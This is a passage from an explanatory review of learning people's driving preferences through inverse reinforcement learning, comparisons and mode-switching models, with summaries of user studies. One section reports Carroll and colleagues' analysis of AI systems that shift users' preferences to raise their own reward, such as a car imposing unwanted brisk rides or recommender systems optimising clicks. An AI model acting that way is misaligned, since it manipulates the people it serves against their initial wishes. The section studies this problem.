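| Considers the whole manoeuvre | 33% | 69% | 6% |
| Looks four seconds ahead | 69% | 91% | 85% |

Chan and colleagues also found that an approximate model of a person's bias was often good enough. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength usually gave much better results than assuming noisy rationality. So did using a model with the wrong kind of short-sightedness, such as one that plans only a few steps ahead when the person actually has a low discount factor. Most of these tests used very small artificial problems, and real people probably have several biases at once.

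Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a nearly correct model of a person can, in the worst case, lead to a very inaccurate reward. For any set of recordings with continuous actions, such as steering angles, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the researcher's model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared error in the reward weights can exceed half the largest possible squared error.

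The proof constructs this person from the recordings. Suppose a recording contains a steering angle of exactly 2.317 degrees. The imagined driver behaves as the model predicts, except that under their true reward they strongly favour angles within a tiny range around 2.317. They have a similar quirk for every other recorded action. The ranges are so narrow that the driver's overall behaviour hardly differs from the model's predictions, but the researcher, who doesn't know about the quirks, infers a completely different reward. Hong and colleagues point out that real people are unlikely to have biases tailored to the data.

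Under stronger conditions, they proved that the error stays in proportion:

expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average difference between the person and the model

The difference is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The first condition is that a single reward fits best, which rules out unlimited ambiguity of the kind found in dense traffic. The second is strong log-concavity for both the person and the model, meaning that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the weights, curves downwards everywhere by at least c. Roughly, if raising a weight makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a small navigation problem that breaks this condition, because moving up is best when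 the reward parameter is low or high but not in between.

For a weighted sum of features, c depends on how much the features vary among the available options. If closeness is always half of speed, c is zero and the bound doesn't limit the error. Even when c is positive, the bound can be too loose to be useful. For the driver near the exit, if the only unknown is a weight on overtaking between 0 and 1.5, the bound on the squared error is about 6.4, but the squared error can't exceed 2.25 in that range. The bound is useful mainly when the model is already close to the truth.

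In the experiments, the error in the inferred reward did shrink as the model of the person improved. These used simulated people who were short-sighted, overconfident or still learning, and recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. In Lunar Lander, the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad, so inferring it was much easier than inferring a driver's reward weights. The two studies are compatible, since assuming that a very short-sighted person is noisily rational is a large modelling error. Researchers can't calculate the bound, though, because they would have to compare the person's behaviour with the model's predictions under the person's true reward, which is unknown.

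### Preferences, planning and beliefs

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made this problem general in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They treat behaviour as the product of a reward and a planning process, and argue that behaviour alone can't separate the two. At least four kinds of driver would overtake before the exit 69% of the time:

- one who looks four seconds ahead and doesn't care about overtaking as such
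- one who considers the whole manoeuvre and enjoys overtaking
- one who has exactly the opposite preferences to the second driver and tends to pick whatever they value less
- one who values nothing and overtakes out of habit

More varied recordings can distinguish the first two drivers. When there is no exit ahead and no need to brake, the first still overtakes 69% of the time and the second 91%. But the third driver behaves like the second in every situation, and the fourth can match any driver if given a suitable habit for each one.

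Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the behaviour doesn't rule out the last two, even if they seem far-fetched, because they need hardly any information beyond a description of the behaviour itself. The true explanation, which describes human values and biases separately, is probably more complicated. They conclude that researchers have to add assumptions about what people value or how they plan, and that these assumptions cannot come from observing behaviour.

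Beliefs are a further unknown. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares IRL with a branch of economics that infers preferences from sequences of choices. In both fields, a person's behaviour depends on their reward, their discount factor and their beliefs about what each action will lead to. With 10 situations and 3 actions, behaviour provides 20 independent numbers, but by Rawat and Rust's count, the reward, discount factor and beliefs have 321 unknowns in total.

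Economists often deal with this by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. If vans brake for merging cars 30% of the time, the researcher assumes that the driver expects that rate. The assumption is plausible for a slip road the driver uses every day, but much less so for crashes, since few drivers have had enough of them to learn how likely they are. A driver who leaves little room may think a crash is almost impossible, and the inferred reward function would then understate how much they want to avoid one.

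One response is to learn people's biases from data as well. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 with demonstrations from several similar tasks. Hong and colleagues report that Shah's team concluded it is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. Chan and colleagues note that the benefit over assuming noisy rationality was very limited, which Shah's team attributed to the neural network they used for planning.

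Another response is to study people in situations where the reward is known. Rawat and Rust describe work that inferred professional tennis players' beliefs about their serves, assuming that the players wanted to win the game. Driving has no such obvious score, except in driving games like the one Kim and colleagues used. What researchers learn from such games about foresight or attitudes to risk could apply to real roads, if people drive the same way when a crash is real.

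Changing the environment can also help. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing a person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences is enough to determine their reward up to a constant. This still requires knowing how the person plans and what they believe, so it doesn't rule out the driver with opposite preferences.

Comparisons offer a different kind of evidence, because a passenger who watches both manoeuvres to the end sees the hard braking and doesn't have to predict it. If the driver who keeps overtaking before the exit prefers the clip in which the car stays behind, short-sightedness is a better explanation than a love of overtaking. This conclusion assumes that people's answers about finished trajectories reflect their values better than their driving does. The assumption is reasonable, but it is the sort that Armstrong and Mindermann say has to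 come from outside the data.

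## The assumption that preferences stay the same

Stationarity is the assumption that a person's reward function stays the same across all of their data. It can still hold for a driver who misjudges a gap or looks only four seconds ahead. Without it, each answer could have its own weights, and more data wouldn't help because every new answer would add another set to infer. Researchers who give up stationarity therefore need another assumption about how the weights change. Constant weights are easier to defend for the minute of motorway driving that Huang and colleagues recorded per driver than for the 256 rides that Mo and colleagues simulated per passenger.

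Preferences can change in at least four ways. A person may want one driving style as a driver and another as a passenger. They may care more about distance from other cars in rain or heavy traffic. A mood or a deadline may make them impatient for an hour. Experience with automated cars may change what they like over months.

The first two kinds of change are the easiest to handle, because the car can identify the driver and detect rain. If a passenger's weight on speed is 2 on dry roads and 1 in rain, the engineer can add a feature that equals speed when it rains and 0 otherwise. Fixed weights of 2 on speed and −1 on the new feature then describe the passenger's preferences in both conditions. This doesn't work when the car can't detect that the passenger is in a hurry. When preferences change slowly, there is no clear moment at which one set of weights replaces another.

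### One set of weights for a changing person

Suppose a user compares two merges, yielding to a van or going ahead of it. The user picks yielding 90% of the time when calm and 10% when hurried. In the choice formula, these percentages correspond to reward differences of +2.2 and −2.2. If half the answers come from each state, the user picks yielding in 50% of the comparisons. A model that assumes fixed preferences then infers a difference of 0, meaning indifference, although the user has a strong preference in both states.

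The same arithmetic made two opposed groups of raters look indifferent. Fitting a separate reward to each person addresses that problem, but it doesn't help when one person's own answers conflict. Collecting more answers only strengthens the wrong conclusion that the person is indifferent. A car that treats the two merges as equally good will often choose the one the user would pick only 10% of the time.

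If the user is calm for 80% of the answers, yielding wins 74% of the comparisons, and the inferred reward difference is about 1.05. That is less than half the real difference when the user is calm, and it has the wrong sign when the user is in a hurry. The car will yield every time, even when the user is late.

The order of the answers also matters if the car learns as it goes. Suppose it considers only the calm and hurried reward functions. Each choice of the yielding merge multiplies the odds of the calm reward by nine, and each choice of the other merge divides them by nine. After 20 answers from a calm user, typically 18 for yielding and two against, the odds are 9¹⁶ to 1, or about two quadrillion to one. If the user is then in a hurry for the rest of the week, it takes about 20 more answers for the odds to return to even.

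One remedy is to give older answers less weight. If each new answer reduces the influence of all earlier ones by 10%, the car needs only about six hurried answers to get back to even odds. But it never has more than ten answers' worth of evidence, so it learns less about a passenger whose preferences are constant. This method works better for slow changes than for moods, because the car would stay several answers behind a passenger who is hurried every morning and calm every evening.

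### From driver to passenger

Demonstrations come from drivers, but the car that learns from them will carry passengers. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people want the same driving style in both roles. Fifteen students first drove a 9.6-mile simulated route, using a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. At a later date, they rode as passengers through four tasks from that route, each in four styles: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another participant's.

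The students didn't know that one of the styles was theirs. Some people in pilot tests had recognised their own clumsy braking, so Basu and colleagues adjusted the simulator's controls, changed the scenery and smoothed the recorded paths. The students rated each style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers compared the styles using a defensiveness score, an average of measurements such as the gap to the car in front, the braking distance and the speed in turns.

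On average, participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own, and nine of the 15 preferred a different style from their own on at least one task. On each task, between 46% and 67% failed to recognise their own driving. One participant, shown a replay of their own lane change, complained that "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably". The correlation in defensiveness was 0.86 between the style participants preferred and the style they thought was theirs, but only 0.40 between the style they thought was theirs and their actual style.

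Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car that drives the way they think they drive. The high correlation could also arise if participants assumed that the style they liked best was their own. The analysis treats about 60 ratings from 15 people as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Still, if the finding is right, more recordings of a person's driving won't correct the error in inferring what they want as a passenger, because the recordings only give a more precise estimate of how they drive.

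In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026) had 14 people drive a simulated motorway and then ride along it in an automated car. As passengers, they could adjust the car's driving style, including its following distance and how it accelerated and overtook. The automated drives were slower and smoother than the manual ones, with larger gaps and a more central lane position.

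Some of this difference may come from the software, since a computer can hold a lane more steadily than a person whatever the passenger prefers. The larger following distances are better evidence of a preference, because participants could set them directly. Everyone drove first and rode second, so the study can't separate the change of role from the effect of practice in the simulator.

In *MAVERIC*, Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) found that the shift towards caution is far from universal. They trained a neural network on 30 people's driving to summarise each person's style in three numbers. One direction of change in these numbers corresponds to scores on a questionnaire about aggressive driving, so moving a person's numbers along it produces a more aggressive or more cautious version of their style. Another 24 people drove on a simulated two-lane highway in light traffic, then rode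 with a copy of their style and with altered versions of it.

More than 20% of participants preferred the aggressive version and more than 25% the cautious one. People who scored higher on conscientiousness tended to rate the cautious car as more competent than the copy of their own driving (a correlation of 0.71), while people who reported driving fast tended to favour the aggressive one. Schrum and colleagues call these links exploratory, and they tested many links on only 24 people. The copies matched participants' speed with an accuracy of about 94% but their time gaps with only about 80%, so some people may have rejected the copy because it didn't drive like them. Even so, a designer who made every learned reward a little more cautious would probably misjudge what a sizeable minority want.

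### Traffic and weather

In the study by Basu and colleagues, the difference between people's own and preferred driving styles depended on the task (F(3,58) = 4.13, p = 0.01). Participants preferred significantly more defensive driving than their own in two tasks: a lane change with another car approaching fast and a left turn at traffic lights. In an easier lane change, the average choice was more aggressive than their own driving. However, several participants had left more room in that task than even the defensive car did, so they were counted as preferring more aggressive driving if they chose that car. A wider choice of styles might have given a different result.

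Basu and colleagues found that the gap between people's own driving style and the style they preferred varied between tasks, and they interpret this as preferences changing with context. The variation doesn't show one person changing over time, and a fixed reward function could also produce it. Suppose a passenger has weights of 2 on speed and −1 on closeness, and hanging back reduces closeness by 0.4. On an open road, hanging back reduces speed by only 0.1, so the reward rises by 0.2. In dense traffic, where other cars keep moving into the space ahead, it reduces speed by 0.3, so the reward falls by 0.2. The passenger therefore prefers defensive driving on the open road and assertive driving in traffic, even though the weights stay the same.

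Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, compared the same four driving styles in different conditions. In a simulator with a moving cabin, 32 people rode along a winding rural road in clear weather and in rain, meeting four oncoming trucks on each ride. The styles differed mainly in steering. The passive style cut corners only slightly and moved aside for oncoming traffic, the second aimed for the centre of the lane, and the sporty style cut corners sharply. The fourth replayed the participant's own steering, which the researchers had secretly recorded in the same weather.

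After the rides, participants gave the passive car an average of 8.40 out of 10 for comfort, ahead of the lane-centred car (7.92), their own replay (7.06) and the sporty car (5.80). The table shows how relaxed they felt at set points during the rides, and higher numbers mean more relaxed.

| Condition | Passive | Lane centre | Own replay | Sporty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 1.46 | 1.04 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
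| Rain | 1.19 | 1.17 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| No oncoming traffic | 1.34 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Oncoming truck | 1.31 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.10 |

The styles rank in the same order in every row, but the gaps between them change. In rain, the passive car's lead over the lane-centred car shrinks from 0.42 to 0.02, while the sporty car falls further behind. Replays of participants' own driving do slightly better in rain, though the difference is not significant. Haselberger and colleagues suggest that participants had steered more carefully in the rain.

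These are averages over 32 people, so some may have changed their ranking even though the group did not. Ten others had to stop because of motion sickness, which probably removed the people who mind rough steering most. Chen Peng, in a University of Leeds thesis, also found that passengers rated a defensive style the most comfortable, especially on more challenging roads, whether they sought thrills or avoided them. On this evidence, difficult conditions make a bad style feel worse more often than they reverse people's preferences.

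### A passing mood

To detect a reversal like that of the calm and hurried user, the same person has to judge the same driving styles in different states. *Happy Driver* (Phinnemore, Cimolino and colleagues, 2021) did this online with 182 people. Participants watched a 45-second video meant to make them feel calm (a nature scene), neutral (a walk through London) or excited (a runner's comeback victory). They then watched 45 seconds of conservative, moderate or aggressive driving from a computer game and rated how satisfied they were with it. Each participant saw all nine combinations of mood video and driving style.

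The aggressive style got the lowest scores in every mood, including excitement. A mismatch between mood and driving style still predicted lower satisfaction, so an excited viewer may be less bored by fast driving than a calm one.

The test was mild, since participants felt no acceleration. The aggressive video also showed much denser traffic than the conservative one, which may have made it unpleasant regardless of the car's driving style. More importantly, being excited by a race doesn't give a viewer a reason to arrive sooner, and the experiment didn't include anyone with a deadline, such as a person about to miss a train.

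*Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (2026) describes a system that would take such pressures into account. In one example, an anxious passenger has to pick up a child from school quickly. They have back or joint pain, don't trust the car and keep checking the time. The system summarises this as high urgency and a preference for efficiency, and selects an aggressive driving objective. The hurry supports that choice, but the pain and distrust suggest a gentler one. Detecting a passenger's state is therefore not enough to infer their reward function. A researcher would still have to ask passengers in that state how they want the car to drive.

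Mood also affects how people drive, but not necessarily by changing what they value. In *The influence of driver's mood on car following and glance behaviour*, Zimasa, Jamson and Henson used music and mental imagery to make drivers in a simulator feel neutral, happy, sad or angry. They attribute the effects to mind wandering. A sad driver who follows the car in front at an unusual distance may not be paying attention. A model that lets the reward change with mood could wrongly represent this as a new preference about distance.

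### The same people a year later

Few studies have retested the same passengers. In *Long-Term One-Year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving*, Beggiato, Hollander and colleagues (2026) tested 28 people aged 20 to 72 in a driving simulator twice, one year apart. Each time, participants took one automated drive through a city and another in which the car repeatedly came up close behind a truck. They pressed a hand-held lever to rate their discomfort from 0 to 100.

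The city drive was identical both times, and people's average discomfort in the two drives had a rank correlation of 0.706. For the truck drives, the correlation was 0.823, even though the researchers had reduced the smallest gap from 9.2 to 2.7 metres and average discomfort had risen. Most people who were uneasy in the first year were still uneasy in the second, so Beggiato and colleagues call discomfort a relatively stable trait, as long as people have no relevant learning experiences in between.

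It is less clear what the stable trait is. In the first year, discomfort in the city drive had a correlation of 0.776 with discomfort in the truck drive, slightly higher than the correlation between two identical drives a year apart. Much of what stayed the same may be a general tendency to feel uneasy in automated cars, or to press the lever. Seven participants didn't press it at all during the first city drive, and four of them didn't press it in the second either.

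Participants never chose between driving styles, so their stable level of unease doesn't show that their reward weights stayed the same. They could have become more willing to trade distance for speed without changing their place in the ranking. Two laboratory visits also can't show how people's preferences differ between a relaxed Sunday and a Monday morning when they're running late.

Habits with automation can change within weeks. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, describe an earlier four-week trial with a Volvo that could keep its distance and stay in its lane. Later in the trial, drivers were more likely to disengage visually and manually from driving when using both functions than when driving themselves. They may have come to trust the system more, which would be a change in belief,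 or become more willing to take risks.

None of these studies had the same passengers choose between the same styles over many weeks, which would be a direct test of slow change. Shah and colleagues list changes in preference over time as future work.

### Changed behaviour with an unchanged reward

The simulated passengers of Mo and colleagues show how a fixed formula can produce choices that look like a changing preference. Bob looks inside the car while he feels well, looks outside when his motion sickness reaches 0.8, and closes his eyes when it reaches 2, but the formula for his emotions stays the same. If a researcher recorded the choices of another passenger, Zoey, but not how close she was to her sickness threshold, they would conclude that she had changed her mind about speed during the trip.

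People who are still learning raise a similar problem. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner with a fixed reward function who finds out from experience how rewarding each action is. An observer sees the learner's actions but not the rewards, and tries to infer the reward function.

Suppose a driver with weights of 2 on speed and −1 on closeness is new to a slip road. Merging ahead of a van has a speed value of 0.9 and a closeness value of 0.6, but the driver expects a closeness of 1.0 because they don't know that vans there usually make room. They therefore value this merge at 0.8 instead of 1.2. Merging behind the van is worth 1.0, so the driver merges ahead 45% of the time at first and 55% after learning how much room there is. A model with changing weights could fit this change in behavior by gradually reducing the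 driver's aversion to closeness.

Averaging over all the choices works better here than it does for the calm and hurried user, because the driver's error eventually stops. If the driver makes 50 merges with the wrong expectation and 450 with the right one, they go ahead in 54% of them, which is close to the correct 55%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a general version of this. They assume that the learner chooses by the exponential formula, using estimates that approach the true rewards quickly enough. The observer counts how often the learner picks each action and works backwards through the formula:

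estimated reward = (log frequency of the action − average log frequency of all actions) / β + a constant

Here β is the rationality coefficient, which the observer must know. The learner must also have tried every action at least once. If these conditions hold and no action becomes too rare, the average error shrinks towards zero with high probability. When the learner moves between different situations, errors in rare situations count for less in the guarantee. It therefore offers little assurance about driving emergencies, in which the driver has also had few chances to learn.

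The results are much weaker for a learner who may not follow the exponential formula. Suppose the observer knows only that the learner's average loss, relative to always taking the best action, approaches zero. The observer can eventually identify the best action by guessing the learner's most recent one, but may never find out how good the others are. A driver who always merges behind a van might think merging ahead is terrible or just as good. If the usual merge is blocked, a car that learned from this driver has no basis for choosing the next best option.

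Both results concern idealised learners and assume the true reward function stays fixed. Asking drivers to compare finished trajectories could help test this assumption. A driver who has only learned that vans make room should give the same answers about two fully visible merges as before, but the answers should differ if the driver's preferences have changed.

### A car that changes what its passengers want

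The way a car drives can itself change its passengers' preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a mathematical model of this problem for AI systems in general. In a standard Markov decision process, the usual model of planning, each action changes the situation and earns a reward. Carroll and colleagues add θ, a description of everything about a person that affects how they judge the outcome, including their beliefs and emotions. An action can then change θ as well:

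P(next situation, next θ given the current situation, current θ and action)

Suppose a passenger values a gentle ride at 1 and a brisk one at −2. After one brisk ride they get used to it, and from then on value brisk rides at 3 and gentle ones still at 1. A car that adds up the reward the passenger feels on each ride calculates a total of 3 for three gentle rides and −2 + 3 + 3 = 4 for three brisk ones. If it plans at least three rides ahead, it will start with a brisk ride the passenger doesn't want, because that ride makes the passenger value later brisk rides more.

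Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks already maximise this kind of total. They also prove that when a permanent change in preferences leads to a higher average reward in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause it. Making the system plan only one ride ahead would remove the incentive to change preferences in this example, but it creates other problems. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts attention now but loses the user's trust later, so a short-sighted system has no reason to avoid it.

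The alternative is to decide which version of the person should judge the rides. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for making this choice and find a flaw in each.

| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores what they wanted before the system influenced them |
| The person at the start | Can lock in preferences they would have outgrown |
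| The person as they would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping them develop further, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| The person at each moment, with any influence on their development forbidden | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
| The person at the next step only | Permits influence that pays off at once |
| One version that the designers consider right | Requires the designers to justify their choice, and can still lead the person away from that version |
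| Every possible version, each of which must find the system no worse than its absence | May rule out everything except doing nothing |

How the car should treat the passenger in the example depends on the rule. If the passenger's initial preferences count, every ride should be gentle. If their final preferences count, even a single brisk ride is better, because the passenger who has got used to it values it at 3. The last rule would forbid brisk rides if the passenger would have had gentle ones without the system, since the uneasy passenger rates brisk rides worse.

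The same numbers fit both a passenger who overcomes a groundless fear of merging and one who stops objecting to dangerous driving, so we can't tell from them which rule is right. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by changing the story behind one of their examples while keeping its mathematics, which can make the same influence seem desirable or objectionable. They doubt that a single definition of the best behaviour exists, but they are cautiously optimistic about finding acceptable compromises, because people generally manage to help others whose wishes change.

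## A model of comparisons in which the user switches modes

*Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries* (Basu, Bıyık and colleagues, 2019) assumes that a user's preferences change in response to what the user has just experienced on the road. In its model, a user has several reward functions, and each stretch of driving makes some of them more likely to govern the next choice. The method learns the reward functions and the switching rule together from comparisons of short clips.

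### A driver loses patience

In their example, a white car pushes in front of the user's car. The user prefers to slow down and let it in, but finds the sudden braking frustrating. In a similar situation later, the user prefers to close the gap and keep the other car out. Basu's dissertation, *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* (2019), which includes this work, changes the example. The user makes room, but the white car cuts in close anyway and then drives slowly, and the user wants to speed up and overtake it.

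A model with one fixed reward function has to treat these opposite answers as noise. Ordinary comparisons make it hard to build a better model, because each pair of clips is separate and the data don't record what happened just before. Basu and colleagues therefore ask about clips that follow on from one another.

### Reward weights and switching weights

Each mode m has its own reward weights w_m, and within a mode the user follows the usual choice formula. With two modes, one could be cooperative and the other competitive.

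A separate set of weights, β_m, describes the switching. (It has nothing to do with the rationality coefficient β.) These weights give every mode a utility, which is a weighted sum of the features φ of the clip the user has just watched:

U_m = β_m · φ(last clip)

The higher a mode's utility, the more likely the user is to be in that mode next:

P(next mode is m) = exp(U_m) × G(current mode, m) / Z

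G is a table in which the designer states in advance how readily people move from one mode to another. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The method tries to learn the reward weights and the switching weights, which together are called the reward dynamics.

With two modes, only the difference α = β₁ − β₂ affects the probabilities. Suppose the features are speed and closeness, and α = (1.9, −1.6). A fast clip with plenty of room has features (0.8, 0.1). After this clip, the difference in utility is 1.36, so the user is in mode 1 with a probability of 80%. A slow clip in which another car cuts in has features (0.3, 0.9). After this one, the difference is −0.87 and the probability is 30%. Both probabilities assume that G is neutral between the modes.

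Basu and colleagues explain the utility by imagining a calm driver who has just been cut off. The driver thinks that an aggressive driver would have kept a shorter gap and stopped the other car from getting in, and so becomes aggressive. But the formula scores only the clip that the user watched, not what would have happened in another mode. The weights can still capture the result of such thoughts if being cut off reliably makes people more competitive.

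The table G can rule out some mode changes. With defensive, neutral and offensive modes, a designer might let users move only between neighbouring modes, so a defensive user can't jump to the offensive one. A clip's utilities alone might give the three modes probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. If G makes staying defensive and becoming neutral equally easy, a defensive user then has a 40% chance of staying defensive and a 60% chance of becoming neutral. If G allows no moves, the user stays in one mode forever.

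### One clip and two linked comparisons

A hierarchical query starts with a context clip, which the user only watches and which is meant to set their mode. Two clips then continue from where it ended, and the user picks the better one. A second pair continues from the end of the clip they picked, and they choose again. In the model, the mode can change between these steps but stays the same during each one.

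Suppose that in both comparisons, clip A shows the user's car letting another car in and clip B shows it closing the gap. A user in mode 1 picks A with a probability of 0.9, and a user in mode 2 with a probability of 0.2. If the context clip makes mode 1 80% likely, the probability of picking A first is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

Watching A, in which the other car cuts in close, lowers the probability of mode 1 to 30%. The probability of picking A again is then

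0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

The probability of picking A both times is 0.76 × 0.41, or about 0.31. If we also assume that watching B leaves mode 1 at 80%, the four possible pairs of answers have these probabilities:

| First answer | Second answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.31 |
| A | B | 0.45 |
| B | A | 0.18 |
| B | B | 0.06 |

The most probable pair is the one from the story, in which the user gives way once and then refuses. To learn w and α, the computer calculates the probability of the user's actual pair of answers under many candidate values, then updates the probability of each candidate by Bayes' rule.

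### A mode without a memory

In its general form, the model sums over every sequence of modes the user could have gone through. With two modes and two comparisons, there are eight sequences, counting the mode during the context clip. Basu and colleagues simplify this by having the designer specify only which moves are possible and treating all possible moves as equally easy. They then allow every move between the two modes, so every entry of G is ½.

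The current mode now has no effect on the next one, and the probability of a pair of answers a₁ and a₂ splits into two factors:

P(a₁, a₂) = [Σ P(m₁ after the context clip) × P(a₁ in mode m₁)] × [Σ P(m₂ after the chosen clip) × P(a₂ in mode m₂)]

Each sum runs over the two modes, which is why we could multiply 0.76 by 0.41 in the example. The user's first answer affects the second only because it determines which clip they watch in between.

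A real mood would probably last longer than that. Suppose instead that, under G, people were nine times as likely to stay in their mode as to leave it, and the rest of the example stayed the same. A user who picks A first was in mode 1 with probability 0.72 / 0.76, or 95%. The table shows what each version of G implies after the user has watched A.

| | All moves equally easy | Nine times as likely to stay |
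|---|---|---|
| Chance of mode 1 now, if in mode 1 before | 30% | 79% |
| Chance of mode 1 now, if in mode 2 before | 30% | 5% |
| Chance of picking A again | 41% | 73% |

The simplification excludes the right-hand column. With two modes, a designer can make moves free in both directions or forbid some of them, but can't specify that moods tend to last. Basu and colleagues introduced the simplification to remove Z from the formula, but Z is the sum of only two terms in this case, so keeping it would have taken little computing time. They also mention that psychiatrists describe changes of mood with Markov chains, in which the current state affects the next one, but the version Basu and colleagues tested has lost this property.

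A passenger who is late for work doesn't fit this version, because the hurry comes from a deadline and persists whatever the last clip showed. A driver who loses patience only after being cut off three times doesn't fit it either. Longer queries wouldn't help, since the probability would still split into one factor per answer. The second half of a query is equivalent to a new query with A as its context clip.

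A single reward function could also reproduce the example if it had a term for what happened in the previous clip. A reward difference of +1.15 between A and B gives a 76% chance of picking A, and a difference of −0.36 gives 41%. The user then has one fixed reward that depends on recent events, just as a fixed reward can depend on rain. The two models make different predictions for other pairs of clips. In the switching model, the chance of picking A stays between the two modes' values of 20% and 90%, however large the provocation, while the extra term could push it outside that range.

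### Which mode is mode 1

We can't tell from the answers which mode is number 1. If we swap the reward weights of the two modes and reverse the sign of α, the probability of every answer stays the same. In the example, the context clip would then make mode 2 80% likely, and mode 2 would be the mode in which the user picks A nine times out of ten. Statisticians call this problem label switching.

The labelling of the modes matters because the computer estimates each mode's weights by averaging over samples. Suppose the true weights are (2, −1) in one mode and (1, −2) in the other. If half the samples label the modes one way and half the other way, both modes average (1.5, −1.5), and the difference between them disappears.

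Basu and colleagues prevent this by requiring the first number in β₁ to be larger than the first number in β₂, so the first number in α has to be positive. If α = (1.9, −1.6), the swapped version has α = (−1.9, 1.6), which the rule excludes.

The rule works poorly when the first feature has little to do with switching. If the true α is (0.05, −1.6), the rule excludes the swapped version, (−0.05, 1.6), but allows (0.05, 1.6), which predicts nearly the same answers when combined with swapped reward weights. The samples can therefore still mix the two labellings. In the tests without driving, Basu and colleagues drew each true weight from a standard normal distribution, so the first number in α would be within 0.25 of zero for about one simulated user in five.

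### Tests on simulated users

The driving tests used five features: speed, alignment with the road, and closeness to the road's edge, to the lane centre and to other cars. With two modes, the method must learn 15 numbers, five for each reward function and five for α, whereas a fixed reward would need only five.

Basu and colleagues measured success by r, the average cosine similarity between the sampled weights and the true ones. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. This measure ignores length, but the length of α affects how much the user's mode depends on what they just watched. If α were ten times smaller, the probability of mode 1 after the two clips in the example would be 53% and 48% instead of 80% and 30%, but r would be the same.

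Most of the simulated users were "oracles", who always entered the more probable mode and gave the more probable answer. With made-up features and no driving, the estimates for five such users converged well within 600 randomly chosen queries. Driving is harder because a car can't produce every combination of features. For the driving test, Basu and colleagues generated 10,000 queries at random and compared picking from them at random with picking by volume removal, which here favours queries whose four pairs of answers are about equally probable. The table shows the average r for five oracle users at the end of this test, as reported in Basu's dissertation.

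| How the computer picked queries | Reward weights, mode 1 | Reward weights, mode 2 | Switching weights α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume removal | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| At random | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Basu and colleagues conclude that choosing queries speeds up learning, but it did so for only one of the three sets of weights. Results for the other two were slightly worse. An r of 0.60 corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees between the learned and true weights, which is a rough estimate after so many questions. Each query requires two answers, so over 600 queries a user gives 1,200 answers and watches 600 context clips. Bıyık found that 70 ordinary comparisons were enough to learn safe and sensible driving when each person had a single reward function.

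The selection rule may be partly responsible. Volume removal can favour useless questions, including when comparisons are linked. If each comparison showed two identical clips, each of the four possible pairs of answers would have a probability of exactly 25%, which is ideal under the rule. Bıyık suggests choosing hierarchical queries by information gain instead.

Real people are noisier than oracles, so Basu and colleagues also ran a 2,000-query test with five simulated users who picked their answers with the probabilities in the model. The method learned both reward functions and α, but α took the longest. Basu and colleagues attribute the delay to label switching, which the ordering rule had not fully prevented. A more basic difficulty is also that the switching weights affect the answers only through the mode, so the method can't learn much about them until it can tell the modes apart.

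The method learned a mode's weights faster when a user spent more time in that mode. It still learned the less common mode, even though its formula gave both modes equal prior probability.

All these simulated users switched modes by the rule that the method assumes. The tests therefore show that the method can recover the weights, slowly, if people behave this way, but not whether people do. The tests also didn't include any users whose mood lasted longer than one clip.

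### Ten participants

The user study tested two hypotheses: that the learned weights describe how people want the car to drive, and that some people's preferences change with the behaviour of other drivers. Basu and colleagues first used 50 hierarchical queries to learn general reward dynamics. They used the result as the starting point for each of ten participants, so that learning would begin close to legal driving. They don't report how many queries each participant then answered.

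To check the result, they showed participants a context clip followed by five possible continuations, and asked how strongly they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that they would like to ride in the car. Each continuation was the best trajectory under a different reward function:

- the learned weights for mode 1
- the learned weights for mode 2
- a distorted version of the mode 1 weights, with random changes typically half as large as the weights themselves
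- a similarly distorted version of the mode 2 weights
- nearly random weights, with changes typically twice as large as the learned weights

For the two moderately distorted versions, they limited the changes to the weights for staying on the road and avoiding other cars, so that a low rating would not just mean the car had crashed.

Participants rated the trajectories from the two learned reward functions highest, by a statistically significant margin, and the one from nearly random weights lowest. This supports the first hypothesis, because the method had learned something about what people like. It isn't evidence for two modes, because the study didn't include a trajectory from one fixed reward function learned from the same answers. The study therefore didn't test on real people whether reward dynamics match their preferences better than a fixed reward.

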